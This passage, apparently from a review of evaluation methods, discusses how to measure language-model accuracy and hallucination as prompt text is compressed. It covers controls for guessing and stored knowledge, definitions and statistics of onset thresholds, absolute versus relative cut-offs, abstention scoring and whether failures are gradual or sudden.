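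Extracting answers was a problem even before the filter removed anything. In 45 of the study's 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of restriction, the program found an answer in fewer than 95 per cent of the L0 replies. The lowest rate was 3.7 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA. That model's measured accuracy then rose from 1.0 per cent with the full question to 6.0 per cent at L1, which the researchers treat as an artefact. They report an improvement over L0 only where the program extracted at least 95 per cent of the L0 answers. This rule prevents false gains, but it doesn't prevent the false losses that occur when a model's replies become harder to parse as its prompt shrinks.

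The starting score can also vary with the prompt. On the same complete GSM8K questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4 per cent when told to answer "accurately and completely", and 95.1 per cent when told to reason step by step and put the answer on a marked final line. Using 22.4 per cent as A(0) would make R meaningless. The study also has no condition without text, so its results can't be used to calculate the retained benefit.

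The researchers also compared each answer with the same model's answer to the full prompt, using an automatic judge to decide whether each text implied the other. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on BoolQ, only 22.8 per cent of answers passed this test at L1, although 60.9 per cent were correct. This comparison may detect changes that accuracy misses, but the judge became less reliable as the style became more clipped. On pairs of texts constructed to have the same meaning, it wrongly reported a difference in 2.9 per cent of cases at L1, 28.6 per cent at L2 and 50 per cent at L3.

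Removing words from the prompt usually raised costs, because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens and most models wrote more when the prompt was harder to read. At L1, the model labelled GPT-5.4 saved 15.3 input tokens per question but wrote 18 more output tokens, which raised the cost by 15.4 per cent. Costs rose by 3.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fell by 2.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Restricting the answers cut costs for those last three models by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4. It is unclear which model "GPT-5.4" was, because the paper lists it under a version name that belongs to GPT-5 from August 2025.

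### Controls for other causes of a decline

Lost evidence is only one reason accuracy can fall. A convincing test must also account for guessing, lost instructions, damaged questions, unfamiliar style and stored knowledge.

Guessing distorts R only slightly if the model guesses at every level, because A(1) then includes the lucky guesses. The distortion is larger when the model abstains without a text but guesses once it has part of one. For example, a model might score 0.90 on a set of yes/no questions with the full text and 0 with no text, because it abstains. If it then receives a useless fragment and guesses, it will score about 0.50, and R will be 0.56 although the fragment contained no evidence. A second run can control for this by requiring the model to answer every question, including at c = 1. A(1) is then about 0.50, and R for the useless fragment is 0. Using questions with many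 possible answers, such as dates and names, reduces the problem further.

Compressing only the context rules out lost instructions as a cause of falling accuracy, provided that the limit on answer length also stays the same at every level. A fixed answer format also helps. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes questions that end with directions such as "Reply with only the number", which makes the answer easier to extract. Replies that do not follow the format need to be counted separately from wrong answers and abstentions.

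When compression damages the question, the resulting errors can look like a failure to understand the text. Adeyemi and colleagues used LLMLingua-2, the trained "keep or discard" program, to compress whole prompts for three models. At about c = 0.5, it deleted the letters that labelled the multiple-choice options in ARC-Easy. All three models scored 6 to 7 per cent, whereas random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The models may well have been able to answer the science questions, but the prompts no longer contained the labels they had to choose from.

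The control tests the model with neither the context nor the question compressed, with only the context compressed, with only the question compressed, and with both compressed. The drop in accuracy from compressing only the context measures the effect of losing context, and the drop from compressing only the question measures the effect of damaging the question. Compressing both shows whether the two problems make each other worse.

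Style is harder to separate from content, because most compression methods change both. There is good evidence that form alone can affect scores. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in different languages, with the questions and answers always in English. The articles were professional human translations, so the facts should have been nearly the same. On the more demanding questions, scores (word overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1) were on average 0.078 lower in the 16 target languages than in English, a drop of about 17 per cent.

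The equivalent control for graded compression is a text that keeps every fact but uses the clipped style. For example, "Tarnvale moved factory Grimsby 2004" contains the whole answer to the question about the factory. If accuracy falls on texts like this, the style caused the drop. The evaluator can also rewrite a compressed text in ordinary sentences without adding any facts, and attribute any accuracy regained to the change in style.

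Deletion itself may also affect accuracy, for example by breaking the links between sentences. An evaluator can measure this effect by using the same method to remove about the same amount of irrelevant text. For example, one version of the Tarnvale note would lose the eight-word sentence about the factory move, and the other would lose the seven-word sentence about the ferry operator. Over many questions, the difference in accuracy between the two versions estimates how much the evidence itself contributes. Majmudar and Filatova's random deletions were a weaker form of this control, since a random example may also contain useful information.

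Comparing relevant deletion with irrelevant deletion can give a different result from comparing it with the full text, because removing irrelevant material sometimes improves accuracy. In *PoC* (2026), average performance fell on most of seven benchmarks as the text got shorter, but on one it peaked at about c = 0.57, above the score for the full text. Suppose a model scores 0.80 with the full text, 0.85 after irrelevant deletions and 0.60 after relevant ones. The score after relevant deletions is 0.20 lower than with the full text and 0.25 lower than after irrelevant deletions. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how much the evidence contributes, because the two shortened texts are the same length.

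A no-text test most directly addresses the possibility that a model is answering from stored knowledge instead of the supplied text. The test needs to be repeated for every new model. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark, was meant to be unanswerable without its reference texts. Llama-3.3-70B still scores over 26 per cent with no documents, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

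The no-text score, A(1), measures only what a model can answer from stored knowledge alone. A model may know that the city of Vancouver is named after George Vancouver, but be unable to say who a particular actor's birthplace is named after until a passage supplies the birthplace. This knowledge helps at c = 0.5 but not at c = 1, so subtracting A(1) does not remove its effect.

Invented facts deal with this better. Gu and colleagues built two matching collections of documents from the same 161,000 facts, one with real names and one with invented names. They changed the names consistently, so that if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The questions require the same reasoning in both collections, but memories of the real people and places are useless in the invented one. The knowledge advantage is then

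KA = P(real) − P(invented),

where P is the model's performance on each collection. An evaluator could calculate this difference at every compression level. If the real-name curve stays high while the invented-name curve falls, stored knowledge is making up for the missing text.

Invented names need checking as well, because a plausible name may belong to someone. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports a search of The Pile, the only text its models were trained on, for 1,000 names per category, half real and half invented. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the category, and the median invented name appeared no more than twice. Outsiders cannot run this check on most commercial models.

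Recent texts are a more natural alternative. Da Silva and Eicher separated articles published before each model's training cutoff from those published after it, and found that the gap between languages was slightly larger for the later ones. They caution that a publication date cannot prove that an article was absent from the training data. Their articles also came from a religious publisher, the Watchtower Online Library, whose new articles may repeat material from older ones.

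Gu and colleagues found that supplying documents reduced the knowledge advantage but did not eliminate it, so stored knowledge helps even when the model is given relevant text. A curve based on invented names measures how much a model depends on text about unfamiliar subjects, and will probably overstate its dependence on text about familiar ones.

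## How is the point where hallucination begins defined and calculated?

An onset threshold reduces a degradation curve to one number, the compression level at which a model's answers stop being accurate enough. Baxi calls this number Hallucination Onset Compression (HOC) and defines it for the Drill-Down and Fabricate Test as

HOC = max{c : FAR(c) ≥ θ}.

FAR(c), the factual accuracy rate, comes from three model judges, which score the replies at compression level c from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely accurate). Baxi tests five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and HOC is the highest of these at which FAR(c) is at least the cut-off θ of 0.70.

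### The last pass and the first failure

Baxi also describes HOC in words, as the level where accuracy "first falls below" the cut-off, but the formula gives the last level where the model passes. If a model scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40 at the five levels, the formula gives 0.5, where it last passes, and the description gives 0.75, where it first fails. This difference matters little when accuracy falls steadily, because the two results are always neighbouring levels and accuracy crosses the cut-off between them.

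The conflict is serious when the score falls and then recovers. With scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.50, the formula gives HOC = 0.75, although the first failure is at 0.25. A developer who took 0.75 as the onset might think it safe to remove half of the text, even though the model had already failed with a quarter removed.

The dip at 0.25 could be real, because partial text can mislead a model more than no text, and some compression methods drop a fact at one level and restore it at the next. If the evaluator has good reason to think the dip is noise, isotonic regression can smooth it out by finding the closest curve that never rises. In practice, this means averaging neighbouring scores that are out of order. Here 0.60, 0.75 and 0.72 all become 0.69, so the smoothed curve passes at 0 and fails from 0.25 onwards. The margin is only 0.01, and with a cut-off of 0.68 the curve would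 pass as far as 0.75.

Chance biases the two definitions in opposite directions. If a model's true accuracy is 0.68 at all five levels, just below the cut-off, and the evaluator asks 100 new questions at each level, the model has about a 37 per cent chance of scoring 0.70 or more at any one level. The formula takes the highest level that passes, so it gives HOC = 1 in about 37 per cent of tests and some value in about 90 per cent. If the true accuracy is instead 0.72 at every level, just above the cut-off, about 82 per cent of tests will still include at least one failure, and the first-failure rule will report an onset. Adding levels makes both errors more likely unless the evaluator also asks more questions.

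The formula also requires a single score for each level, but the published definition does not specify how to combine the scores for individual replies. The test is a conversation of up to five turns. The first three ask about a real concept, the fourth asks about an invented expert, and the fifth follows up if the model accepted the invention. Suppose a model scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on the first three turns and 0.10 on each of the last two. The average is 0.90 over three turns, 0.70 over four and 0.58 over five, so the same conversation passes easily, exactly meets the threshold or fails, depending on which turns are counted. The first three turns are the natural choice for measuring an onset caused by missing text, because the turns about the invented expert test something else.

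### When there is no crossing to find

If a model fails at every level, including with the full text, no level satisfies the condition in the formula, so HOC has no value. Recording it as 0 would confuse this model with one that passes with the full text and fails at 0.25, which also has HOC = 0. The formula can also hide a failure with the full text. For example, scores of 0.66, 0.72, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 give HOC = 0.25, although the first score is already a failure. Compression cannot be the cause of that failure, but the questions may be too hard for the model, or it may read the text badly.

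At the other extreme, a model may pass at every level. The formula then gives HOC = 1, which looks like a measured onset at c = 1, but the evaluator observed no onset. They cannot extend the scale, because there is no more text to remove. The model could pass by using stored knowledge or guessing, so the questions were unsuitable for finding its onset.

*RULER* (2024), a benchmark that lengthens a model's input instead of shortening it, reports both cases more clearly. It tests inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and gives each model an "effective length", the longest input at which its performance is still acceptable. On the question-answering tasks, Gemini 1.5 still performed acceptably at the longest input, so its effective length is listed as ">128K". Several models did not perform acceptably even at the shortest input and are listed as "<4K". A compression test could similarly report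 "already failing at c = 0" and "no onset up to c = 1".

These labels matter most when an evaluator averages results. Baxi reports one HOC value of 0.969, which is not one of the five levels. Eight concepts would average this value if seven had HOC = 1 and one had 0.75. If Baxi calculated it that way, the figure combines one observed onset with seven cases where none was observed. It would be more informative to report how many concepts had an onset and how many did not, and to list the onset levels.

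### Three ways to estimate a crossing

Suppose a model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.74, 0.41 and 0.31 at Baxi's five levels. With θ = 0.70, it passes at level 0.5 and fails at level 0.75. The simplest way to report the onset is "between 0.5 and 0.75", which assumes only that the scores at those two levels are correct. The drawback is that this interval covers a quarter of the scale.

Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two points and finds where it meets the cut-off. If the score is s₁ at level c₁ and s₂ at level c₂, the estimated crossing is

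c* = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁) × (s₁ − θ) ÷ (s₁ − s₂).

For this model, c* = 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.04/0.33 = 0.53. The second decimal place depends on the assumption that the score falls in a straight line between the two levels. If the score had been 0.90 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.75, interpolation would give 0.58, but the whole drop might have happened at 0.51 or at 0.74. Only testing new levels inside the interval can locate the drop more precisely. One extra level at 0.625 would halve the interval, and a second would halve it again.

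Baxi compared the five-level test with three-level and ten-level versions and concluded that five levels were enough to measure HOC, because the models' rankings hardly changed. The rank correlation with the five-level version was 1.00 for three levels and 0.98 for ten. But rankings can agree even when the onsets are located imprecisely. For example, a three-level test can only place a crossing at 0.6 somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

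A fitted curve uses all the scores instead of only two. Psychologists have long used such curves to relate a person's performance to the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the usual form, which for a compression test can be written as

A(c) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(c).

F(c) is an S-shaped curve that falls from about 1 to about 0 as compression removes the text. The guess rate, γ, is the accuracy that remains when the stimulus gives no help. In a compression test, it includes stored knowledge as well as lucky guesses. The lapse rate, λ, is the rate of errors that would occur however strong the stimulus was, such as when a person blinks at the wrong time or a language model errs even with the full text.

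A common choice for F is the logistic curve, F(c) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(c − m))), where m is its midpoint and k its steepness. Setting A(c) equal to θ and solving for c gives the onset:

c* = m + (1/k) × ln[(1 − λ − θ) ÷ (θ − γ)].

The scores above come from a curve with γ = 0.30, λ = 0.10, m = 0.6 and k = 10, rounded to two decimal places. The formula gives c* = 0.6 + 0.1 × ln(0.20/0.40) = 0.53, the same value as interpolation gives. When the curve is smooth and the tested levels are close to the crossing, fitting a curve adds little to interpolation.

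The equation explains the two cases without a crossing. If γ is at least as high as θ, stored knowledge and guessing keep the model from falling below the cut-off at every level of compression. If 1 − λ is below θ, the model cannot reach the cut-off even with the full text. The equation also shows that the onset at a fixed cut-off depends on more than sensitivity to missing text. If λ alone rises from 0.10 to 0.20, c* moves from 0.53 to 0.46. The model with the higher λ loses its accuracy over the same range of compression but starts closer to the cut-off.

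Leaving out the lapse rate can distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who completes six blocks of about 50 trials and answers every trial in the easiest block correctly. They then suppose that the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly, which lowers that block's score from 1.00 to 0.98. If the fit excludes lapses, this one error nearly halves the steepness of the curve, from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve without lapses predicts almost no errors on easy trials, so it has to be much flatter to make even one error plausible. When the fit includes lapses, the steepness is 1.062, almost the same as before the error.

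The same problem affects a prominent measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits a logistic curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths. It reports the length at which the curve predicts 50 per cent success as the model's "time horizon". In a check reported in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), changing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. Across a range of reasonable fits, including isotonic regression and a logistic curve with a small lapse rate, the model's 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2.

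A fitted threshold may also not match the scores around it. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60 per cent of the tasks that take one to two hours. It failed all the tasks that take two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. A bracketing interval would have placed the crossing between these two groups of tasks, above the fitted value.

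Five compression levels are few for fitting a curve with four unknowns. The score at c = 1 largely determines γ and the score at c = 0 largely determines λ, which leaves three scores for the midpoint and the steepness. According to the documentation for Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, data with few or no trials near the ceiling contain almost no information about the lapse rate. An evaluator who wants a fitted onset should therefore ask plenty of questions with the full text, even though no information has been removed from it. Another option is to fit all models with the same steepness. In METR's comparison, that version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With five levels and no strong reason to expect a particular shape, though, the bracketing interval is the safest main result, and interpolation can give a rough estimate of where in the interval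 the crossing lies.

### How much an onset can move by chance

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's GSM8K scores when CAVEWOMAN restricted its answers (82.4 per cent at L0, 72.3 at L1 and 46.9 at L2) show how these calculations work on real data. With a cut-off of 70 per cent, the model passes at L1 and fails at L2, and interpolation puts the crossing at

1 + (72.3 − 70) ÷ (72.3 − 46.9) = 1.09.

With a cut-off of 75 per cent, the model already fails at L1, and the crossing is at (82.4 − 75) ÷ (82.4 − 72.3) = 0.73.

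The decimals only illustrate the method, because L0, L1 and L2 are ordered categories and no set of rules lies 9 per cent of the way from "no function words" to "only nouns and main verbs". The result also doesn't show where hallucination begins, since the model lost no text and the score counts every kind of wrong answer.

Adeyemi and colleagues used 1,319 GSM8K questions. If these are a random sample of similar questions, the standard error of the L1 score is √(0.723 × 0.277 ÷ 1,319), or 1.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 69.9 to 74.7 per cent. The lower end is below the 70 per cent cut-off, so even the first crossing is uncertain. If the true L1 accuracy were 69.9 per cent, the model would fail at L1 and the bracketing interval would change from L1–L2 to L0–L1, although the interpolated crossing would move only from 1.09 to 0.99. With a cut-off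 of 75 per cent, the whole confidence interval for L1 is below the cut-off, so the bracketing interval is more certain.

The reverse holds for GPT-4o. When the filter removed words from its prompts, it scored 89.8 per cent at L0, 74.4 at L1 and 22.1 at L2. The interval around the L1 score runs from about 72.0 to 76.8, so L1 clearly passes a cut-off of 70 per cent but could fall on either side of 75. Interpolation puts the crossing at level 1.08 for the 70 per cent cut-off and 0.96 for 75. No single cut-off is safe for every model, so an evaluator should check how far each score lies from the cut-off before reporting an onset.

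Chance affects scores much more in smaller tests. With 100 questions, the interval around 72.3 per cent would run from about 63.5 to 81.1. If 72.3 per cent were the true accuracy, roughly one test in four would produce a score below 70.

Such errors shift the onset by roughly the error in the score divided by the slope of the curve, so the shift is larger on a flatter curve. If accuracy falls by only 0.20 between c = 0 and c = 1, a score error of 0.05 moves the onset by 0.25, which is a whole step in Baxi's test. If accuracy falls by 0.20 between one level and the next, the same error moves the onset by about 0.06.

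Standard formulas for the error of a threshold assume more data than most tests provide. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, recommend a bootstrap instead. A computer simulates the experiment many times, drawing answers from the fitted curve, and calculates a threshold each time. The middle 95 per cent of these thresholds form the confidence interval. Wichmann and Hill found that its width depends strongly on which stimulus levels the experiment tested, and sometimes on the type of S-shaped curve. As a check, they repeat the simulation from eight other curves close to the fitted one and keep the widest interval.

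An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a curve can resample the real results instead. Questions about the same text tend to be hard or easy together, so the program should draw whole texts at random, with replacement, and then questions within each text. It should keep each question's results at all compression levels together, since they come from the same item. METR resamples in a similar way, drawing families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Some resampled curves may never cross the cut-off, and the evaluator should report how often that happens, because dropping those curves would make the onset look more certain than it is.

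Resampling questions does not account for the judges' errors. In Baxi's test, the three judges' accuracy scores differed by 0.12 on average, and they disagreed most about replies of middling accuracy. Averaging over judges and replies reduces the effect of these errors if they are independent, but not if all three judges share a bias. A score of 0.72 is then weak evidence of passing a cut-off of 0.70.

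### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off can be absolute, such as Baxi's 0.70, which is the same for every model, or relative to how well each model did with the full text. Adeyemi and colleagues use a relative cut-off. They count a model's accuracy as degraded at the first level where it is at least five percentage points below the model's own L0 score, and enter a dash if this never happens. By that rule, both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B degrade at L1 when the filter shortens their GSM8K prompts, although GPT-4o still passes an absolute cut-off of 70 per cent there.

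Absolute and relative cut-offs can rank models in opposite orders, as some of the question-answering results in *RULER* show. The published effective lengths are consistent with an absolute cut-off of 48.6, the score of an older model, Llama2-7B, on 4,000-token inputs. The last column uses a relative cut-off of 80 per cent of each model's own score at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Score at 4K tokens | Score at 128K tokens | Effective length, absolute bar | Effective length, relative cut-off |
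|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-base | 62.7 | 39.6 | 32K | 32K |
| Mistral-base | 53.5 | 2.2 | 8K | 32K |
| LWM-base | 42.7 | 34.6 | <4K | >128K |

LWM-base ranks last of the three under the absolute bar and first under the relative cut-off, because it starts with the lowest score but keeps 81 per cent of it at the longest input. Mistral-base keeps almost none of its score at that length. At 16,000 tokens, Mistral-base scored 48.4, and a score only 0.2 higher would have doubled its effective length.

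*100-LongBench* (2025) argues that tests of long inputs should separate a model's base ability from its ability to cope with length, and uses the score at 4,000 tokens to represent base ability. By the same reasoning, a relative cut-off is better for measuring how sensitive a model is to text missing after compression, but an absolute cut-off is better for deciding whether to use the model. A false statement about a medicine does the same harm whether or not the model was also unreliable with the full leaflet.

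A relative cut-off is reliable only if its baseline is. Claude Haiku 4.5's GSM8K baseline of 22.4 per cent, for example, depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The score rose to 24.6 at L1 and fell to 14.9 at L2, so the five-point rule places its degradation at L2, and a table of thresholds would not show the problem with the baseline. Five points may also be too fine a distinction in small tests, since they amount to two answers in a test of 40 questions.

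A third kind of cut-off uses both ends of the curve. Wichmann and Hill usually define a threshold as the point where F, the part of the curve between guessing and lapsing, equals 0.5. In a compression test, F is close to R(c), the share of the text's benefit that the model retains, so this threshold is the level at which the model has lost half of that benefit. For the curve fitted earlier, the threshold is the midpoint, 0.6, and doubling the lapse rate does not change it. It is a good measure of reliance on the text, but it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate enough to use.

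Baxi does not justify his cut-off of 0.70 well enough for the role it plays. He cites earlier work on acceptable error rates in high-stakes uses and adds that a stricter cut-off of 0.80 gives qualitatively similar findings. But he tells the judges that a score of 0.6 to 0.7 means a "mix of accurate and inaccurate claims", so a reply that scores exactly 0.70 contains false claims and still passes. By the ordinary meaning of the word, the model is hallucinating before it reaches its "hallucination onset". The cut-off marks a level of inaccuracy that the evaluator will not accept, so the evaluator should choose it based on how much harm errors would do in the intended use. Reporting the onset for several cut-offs, such as 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, lets readers apply their own standard and see how much the result depends on it.

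### Scoring false claims and abstentions separately

Accuracy can fall because a model abstains, but Baxi's scoring instructions have no category for abstention. A judge could give "I don't know" a score of 1, since it contains no false claim, or 0, since it contains no correct information. That choice could move the onset by several levels.

A better method sorts every reply into one of four groups: correct, abstained, hallucinated, or wrong in another way. The hallucination rate, H(c), is the share of replies at level c that contain at least one false or unsupported claim, judged against the full text or established facts. The onset is then the first level at which this rate exceeds a chosen limit, h:

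hallucination onset = min{c : H(c) > h}.

The table gives invented results for two models, with 100 questions at each level and no replies in the fourth group. Model X often abstains when the text is inadequate, and Model Y nearly always answers.

| c | X correct (%) | X abstained (%) | X hallucinated (%) | Y correct (%) | Y abstained (%) | Y hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90 | 2 | 8 |
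| 0.25 | 78 | 17 | 5 | 82 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 31 | 7 | 72 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 46 | 45 | 9 | 58 | 2 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 55 | 15 | 42 | 2 | 56 |

With an accuracy cut-off of 70 per cent, Model X fails first, at c = 0.5, and Model Y fails at c = 0.75. HOC based on accuracy would therefore be 0.25 for X and 0.5 for Y, and Y would appear more resistant to hallucination. With a 10 per cent limit on the hallucination rate instead, Y fails first, at c = 0.25, and X fails only at c = 1. At c = 0.5, where Y passes the accuracy test and X fails it, Y hallucinates on 26 questions and X on seven.

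A model that abstained on every question would be useless, but it would never hallucinate and so would have no onset. The hallucination rate should therefore appear next to the abstention rate and, preferably, the hallucination rate among answered questions. At c = 0.5, Model X answered 69 questions and hallucinated on seven, or 10.1 per cent. By this measure, it exceeds the limit at 0.5 instead of 1, still one level later than Model Y. The rate over all questions is needed to estimate how many false statements a system will produce, but the rate over answered questions is more useful for deciding whether to trust a given answer.

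Longer replies also need a count of false claims, because one reply can contain several. If three of a reply's ten claims are false, a judge who scored the share of true claims would give it 0.70, which meets Baxi's cut-off, but the four-group method would class it as hallucinated. That method would put a reply with one false claim out of ten in the same group, so the average number of false claims per reply is needed to distinguish the two.

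Some models, such as those tested by Zhang and colleagues, hallucinate even with the full text, so they may exceed a fixed limit at c = 0. To find where removing text increases hallucination, the evaluator can look for the first level at which H(c) exceeds H(0) by at least a set margin, such as five points, using the same questions at both levels. By that rule, the increase occurs at c = 0.25 for Model Y and c = 0.75 for Model X. Model X's increase is exactly five points, or five replies out of 100, so confirming it would require a larger test.

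## Does a model fail gradually or at a sudden point?

An onset threshold is a single compression level, which suggests that a model can handle missing text up to that level and then starts to fail. An evaluator cannot confirm this from the degradation curve alone, because the curve's shape depends partly on how the evaluator combines the questions and scores the answers.

### How sudden failures produce a smooth curve

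The curve for the five questions about Tarnvale fell steadily, although the model lost each answer in a single step. The same happens with ten questions that each depend on a different one of ten equally long sentences. If the evaluator removes the sentences one at a time, average accuracy falls by 0.1 at each level, from 1.0 to zero.

With a cut-off of 0.70, the model passes at c = 0.3 and fails at c = 0.4, although it answers only one fewer question correctly. Its accuracy falls in a straight line, as it fails the first question at c = 0.1 and can still answer the last one at c = 0.9. If all ten questions instead depended on the sentence that the evaluator removes fourth, accuracy would stay at 1.0 up to c = 0.3 and drop to zero at c = 0.4, but the onset would be the same.

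An evaluator can distinguish these cases by recording the compression level at which the model first fails each question. These thresholds run from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first case and are all 0.4 in the second. Publishing the lowest, median and highest thresholds next to the average onset would show the difference.

Even a sudden drop in performance is weak evidence of a breaking point in the model. Whether the decline is sudden or gradual, the thresholds depend on where the answers were in the text and the order in which text was removed. A record of which decisive facts remain at each compression level can show whether the curve mostly reflects the loss of those facts. If the model fails many questions at c = 0.6 while the facts needed to answer them are still present, something else about the compressed text is causing difficulty, which would be a more interesting result.

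Asking each question only once at each compression level can hide a gradual decline. An average accuracy of 0.50 on ten questions might mean that the model always gets five right and five wrong, or that it has an even chance on each one. If the evaluator asks every question 20 times at each level, with random sampling turned on, the model will score 20 or 0 on each question in the first case and about 10 in the second.

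A smooth average may also hide sudden changes when a model is improving. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn skills in separate chunks, starting with those they need most often. Each skill may appear abruptly, but so many appear at different times that the overall error falls smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this view and links the abrupt changes to particular patterns of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), other researchers have found sudden improvements hidden in a smooth average by measuring a model's errors separately for different groups of examples. All of this work is about training rather than missing text, but splitting the average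 would also help in a compression test.

### How gradual decline produces a sudden failure

The opposite illusion occurs when an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right. If an answer needs five facts, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy on each fact | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
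| 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.08 |

If these are the scores at three successive compression levels, a cut-off of 0.70 puts the onset between the first and second levels when whole answers are scored, and between the second and third when single facts are scored. To score 0.70 on whole answers, the model would need an accuracy of about 0.93 on each fact. A small test exaggerates the collapse further. When the true whole-answer accuracy is 0.08, the model will get every question wrong in about 45 per cent of ten-question tests.

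Whole-answer accuracy also depends on whether errors on individual facts are independent. If a model gets 80 per cent of the facts right in five-fact answers, whole-answer accuracy is 0.80 when the errors always occur together, as when all five facts were in one sentence, but zero when every answer contains exactly one error. An evaluator who scores facts separately should therefore measure whole-answer accuracy directly instead of calculating it from per-fact accuracy.

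This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sudden gains came from how the models were scored. If a model's chance of producing each correct token rises smoothly with size, its chance of getting L tokens right in a row is roughly that probability to the power L, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The formula treats tokens as independent, which they acknowledged is not strictly true.

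They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The models improved abruptly on longer answers when scored by whether the whole answer was right, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens were wrong. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, were right more often than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

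Later work found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that partly trained models improved on two exam benchmarks only once their training error fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the models' probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) covers small models trained to add that differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results formed separate clusters even under a continuous measure, the largest error on any one token.

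The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump. Their index divides the total change by a typical step, so four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get 8.5, below their threshold for a jump. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers the most reasonable reading, which is that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the sharp transitions.

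A compression test should therefore plot a continuous score, such as the share of correct facts or the probability that the model gives the correct answer, next to any pass-or-fail score. If only whole-answer accuracy drops suddenly, the drop probably comes from the scoring. If both scores drop suddenly, the change may be real, but it could still have an ordinary cause. For example, deleting the word "2004" from the Tarnvale note would sharply lower the probability of the right answer.

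### An information budget for yes-or-no claims

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) take a different approach in *Predictable Compression Failures*. They propose a rule for estimating, for each question, whether the model has enough evidence to answer. "Compression" here has its information-theory meaning, in which a model that predicts data well can encode it in fewer bits, and they do not shorten any text.

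The rule applies to claims with a yes-or-no verdict and a set of evidence passages whose order should not matter. The evaluator shuffles the passages several times and, for each ordering k, reads off qₖ, the probability that the model gives to the correct verdict. The rest of the calculation uses a standard measure of how far one probability, q, is from another, p:

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

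The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Chlon and colleagues define four quantities.

| Quantity | Calculation | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Information budget | Average of KL(p_ref, qₖ) over the orderings, where p_ref comes from a trusted reference | Information available |
| Bits-to-Trust | KL(p*, q_lo), where p* is the target reliability and q_lo is the lowest qₖ | Information needed |
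| Information Sufficiency Ratio | Budget ÷ Bits-to-Trust | Answer if it is at least 1, otherwise abstain |
| Risk of Hallucination | 1 − the highest reliability that the budget allows | Remaining risk |

In their example, the target is 95 per cent reliability and the budget is 2.0 nats. If q_lo is 0.10, the model needs 1.994 nats, so the ratio is just over 1 and the model answers. If q_lo is 0.02, it needs 3.519 nats, so the ratio is 0.57 and it abstains.

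On this account, reliability changes gradually. With an average probability of 0.10, budgets of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 nats allow a reliability of at most 0.495, 0.689 and 0.951, respectively. The switch from abstaining to answering is sudden because the evaluator chose a 95 per cent target, so it does not show that the model itself changes abruptly.

The rule also has a serious problem, which is easiest to see when the reference is a known correct answer. Then p_ref is 1 and each term of the budget reduces to −ln qₖ, which grows as the model gives the correct verdict less probability. If that probability is 0.10 in every ordering, the budget is 2.30 nats and the requirement is 1.99, so under the rule the model should answer, although it strongly favours the wrong verdict. If the probability is 0.99 in every ordering, the budget is 0.010 and the requirement is 0.041, so the model should abstain.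 As written, the rule responds mainly to disagreement between orderings, because one very low qₖ raises the requirement more than it raises the budget.

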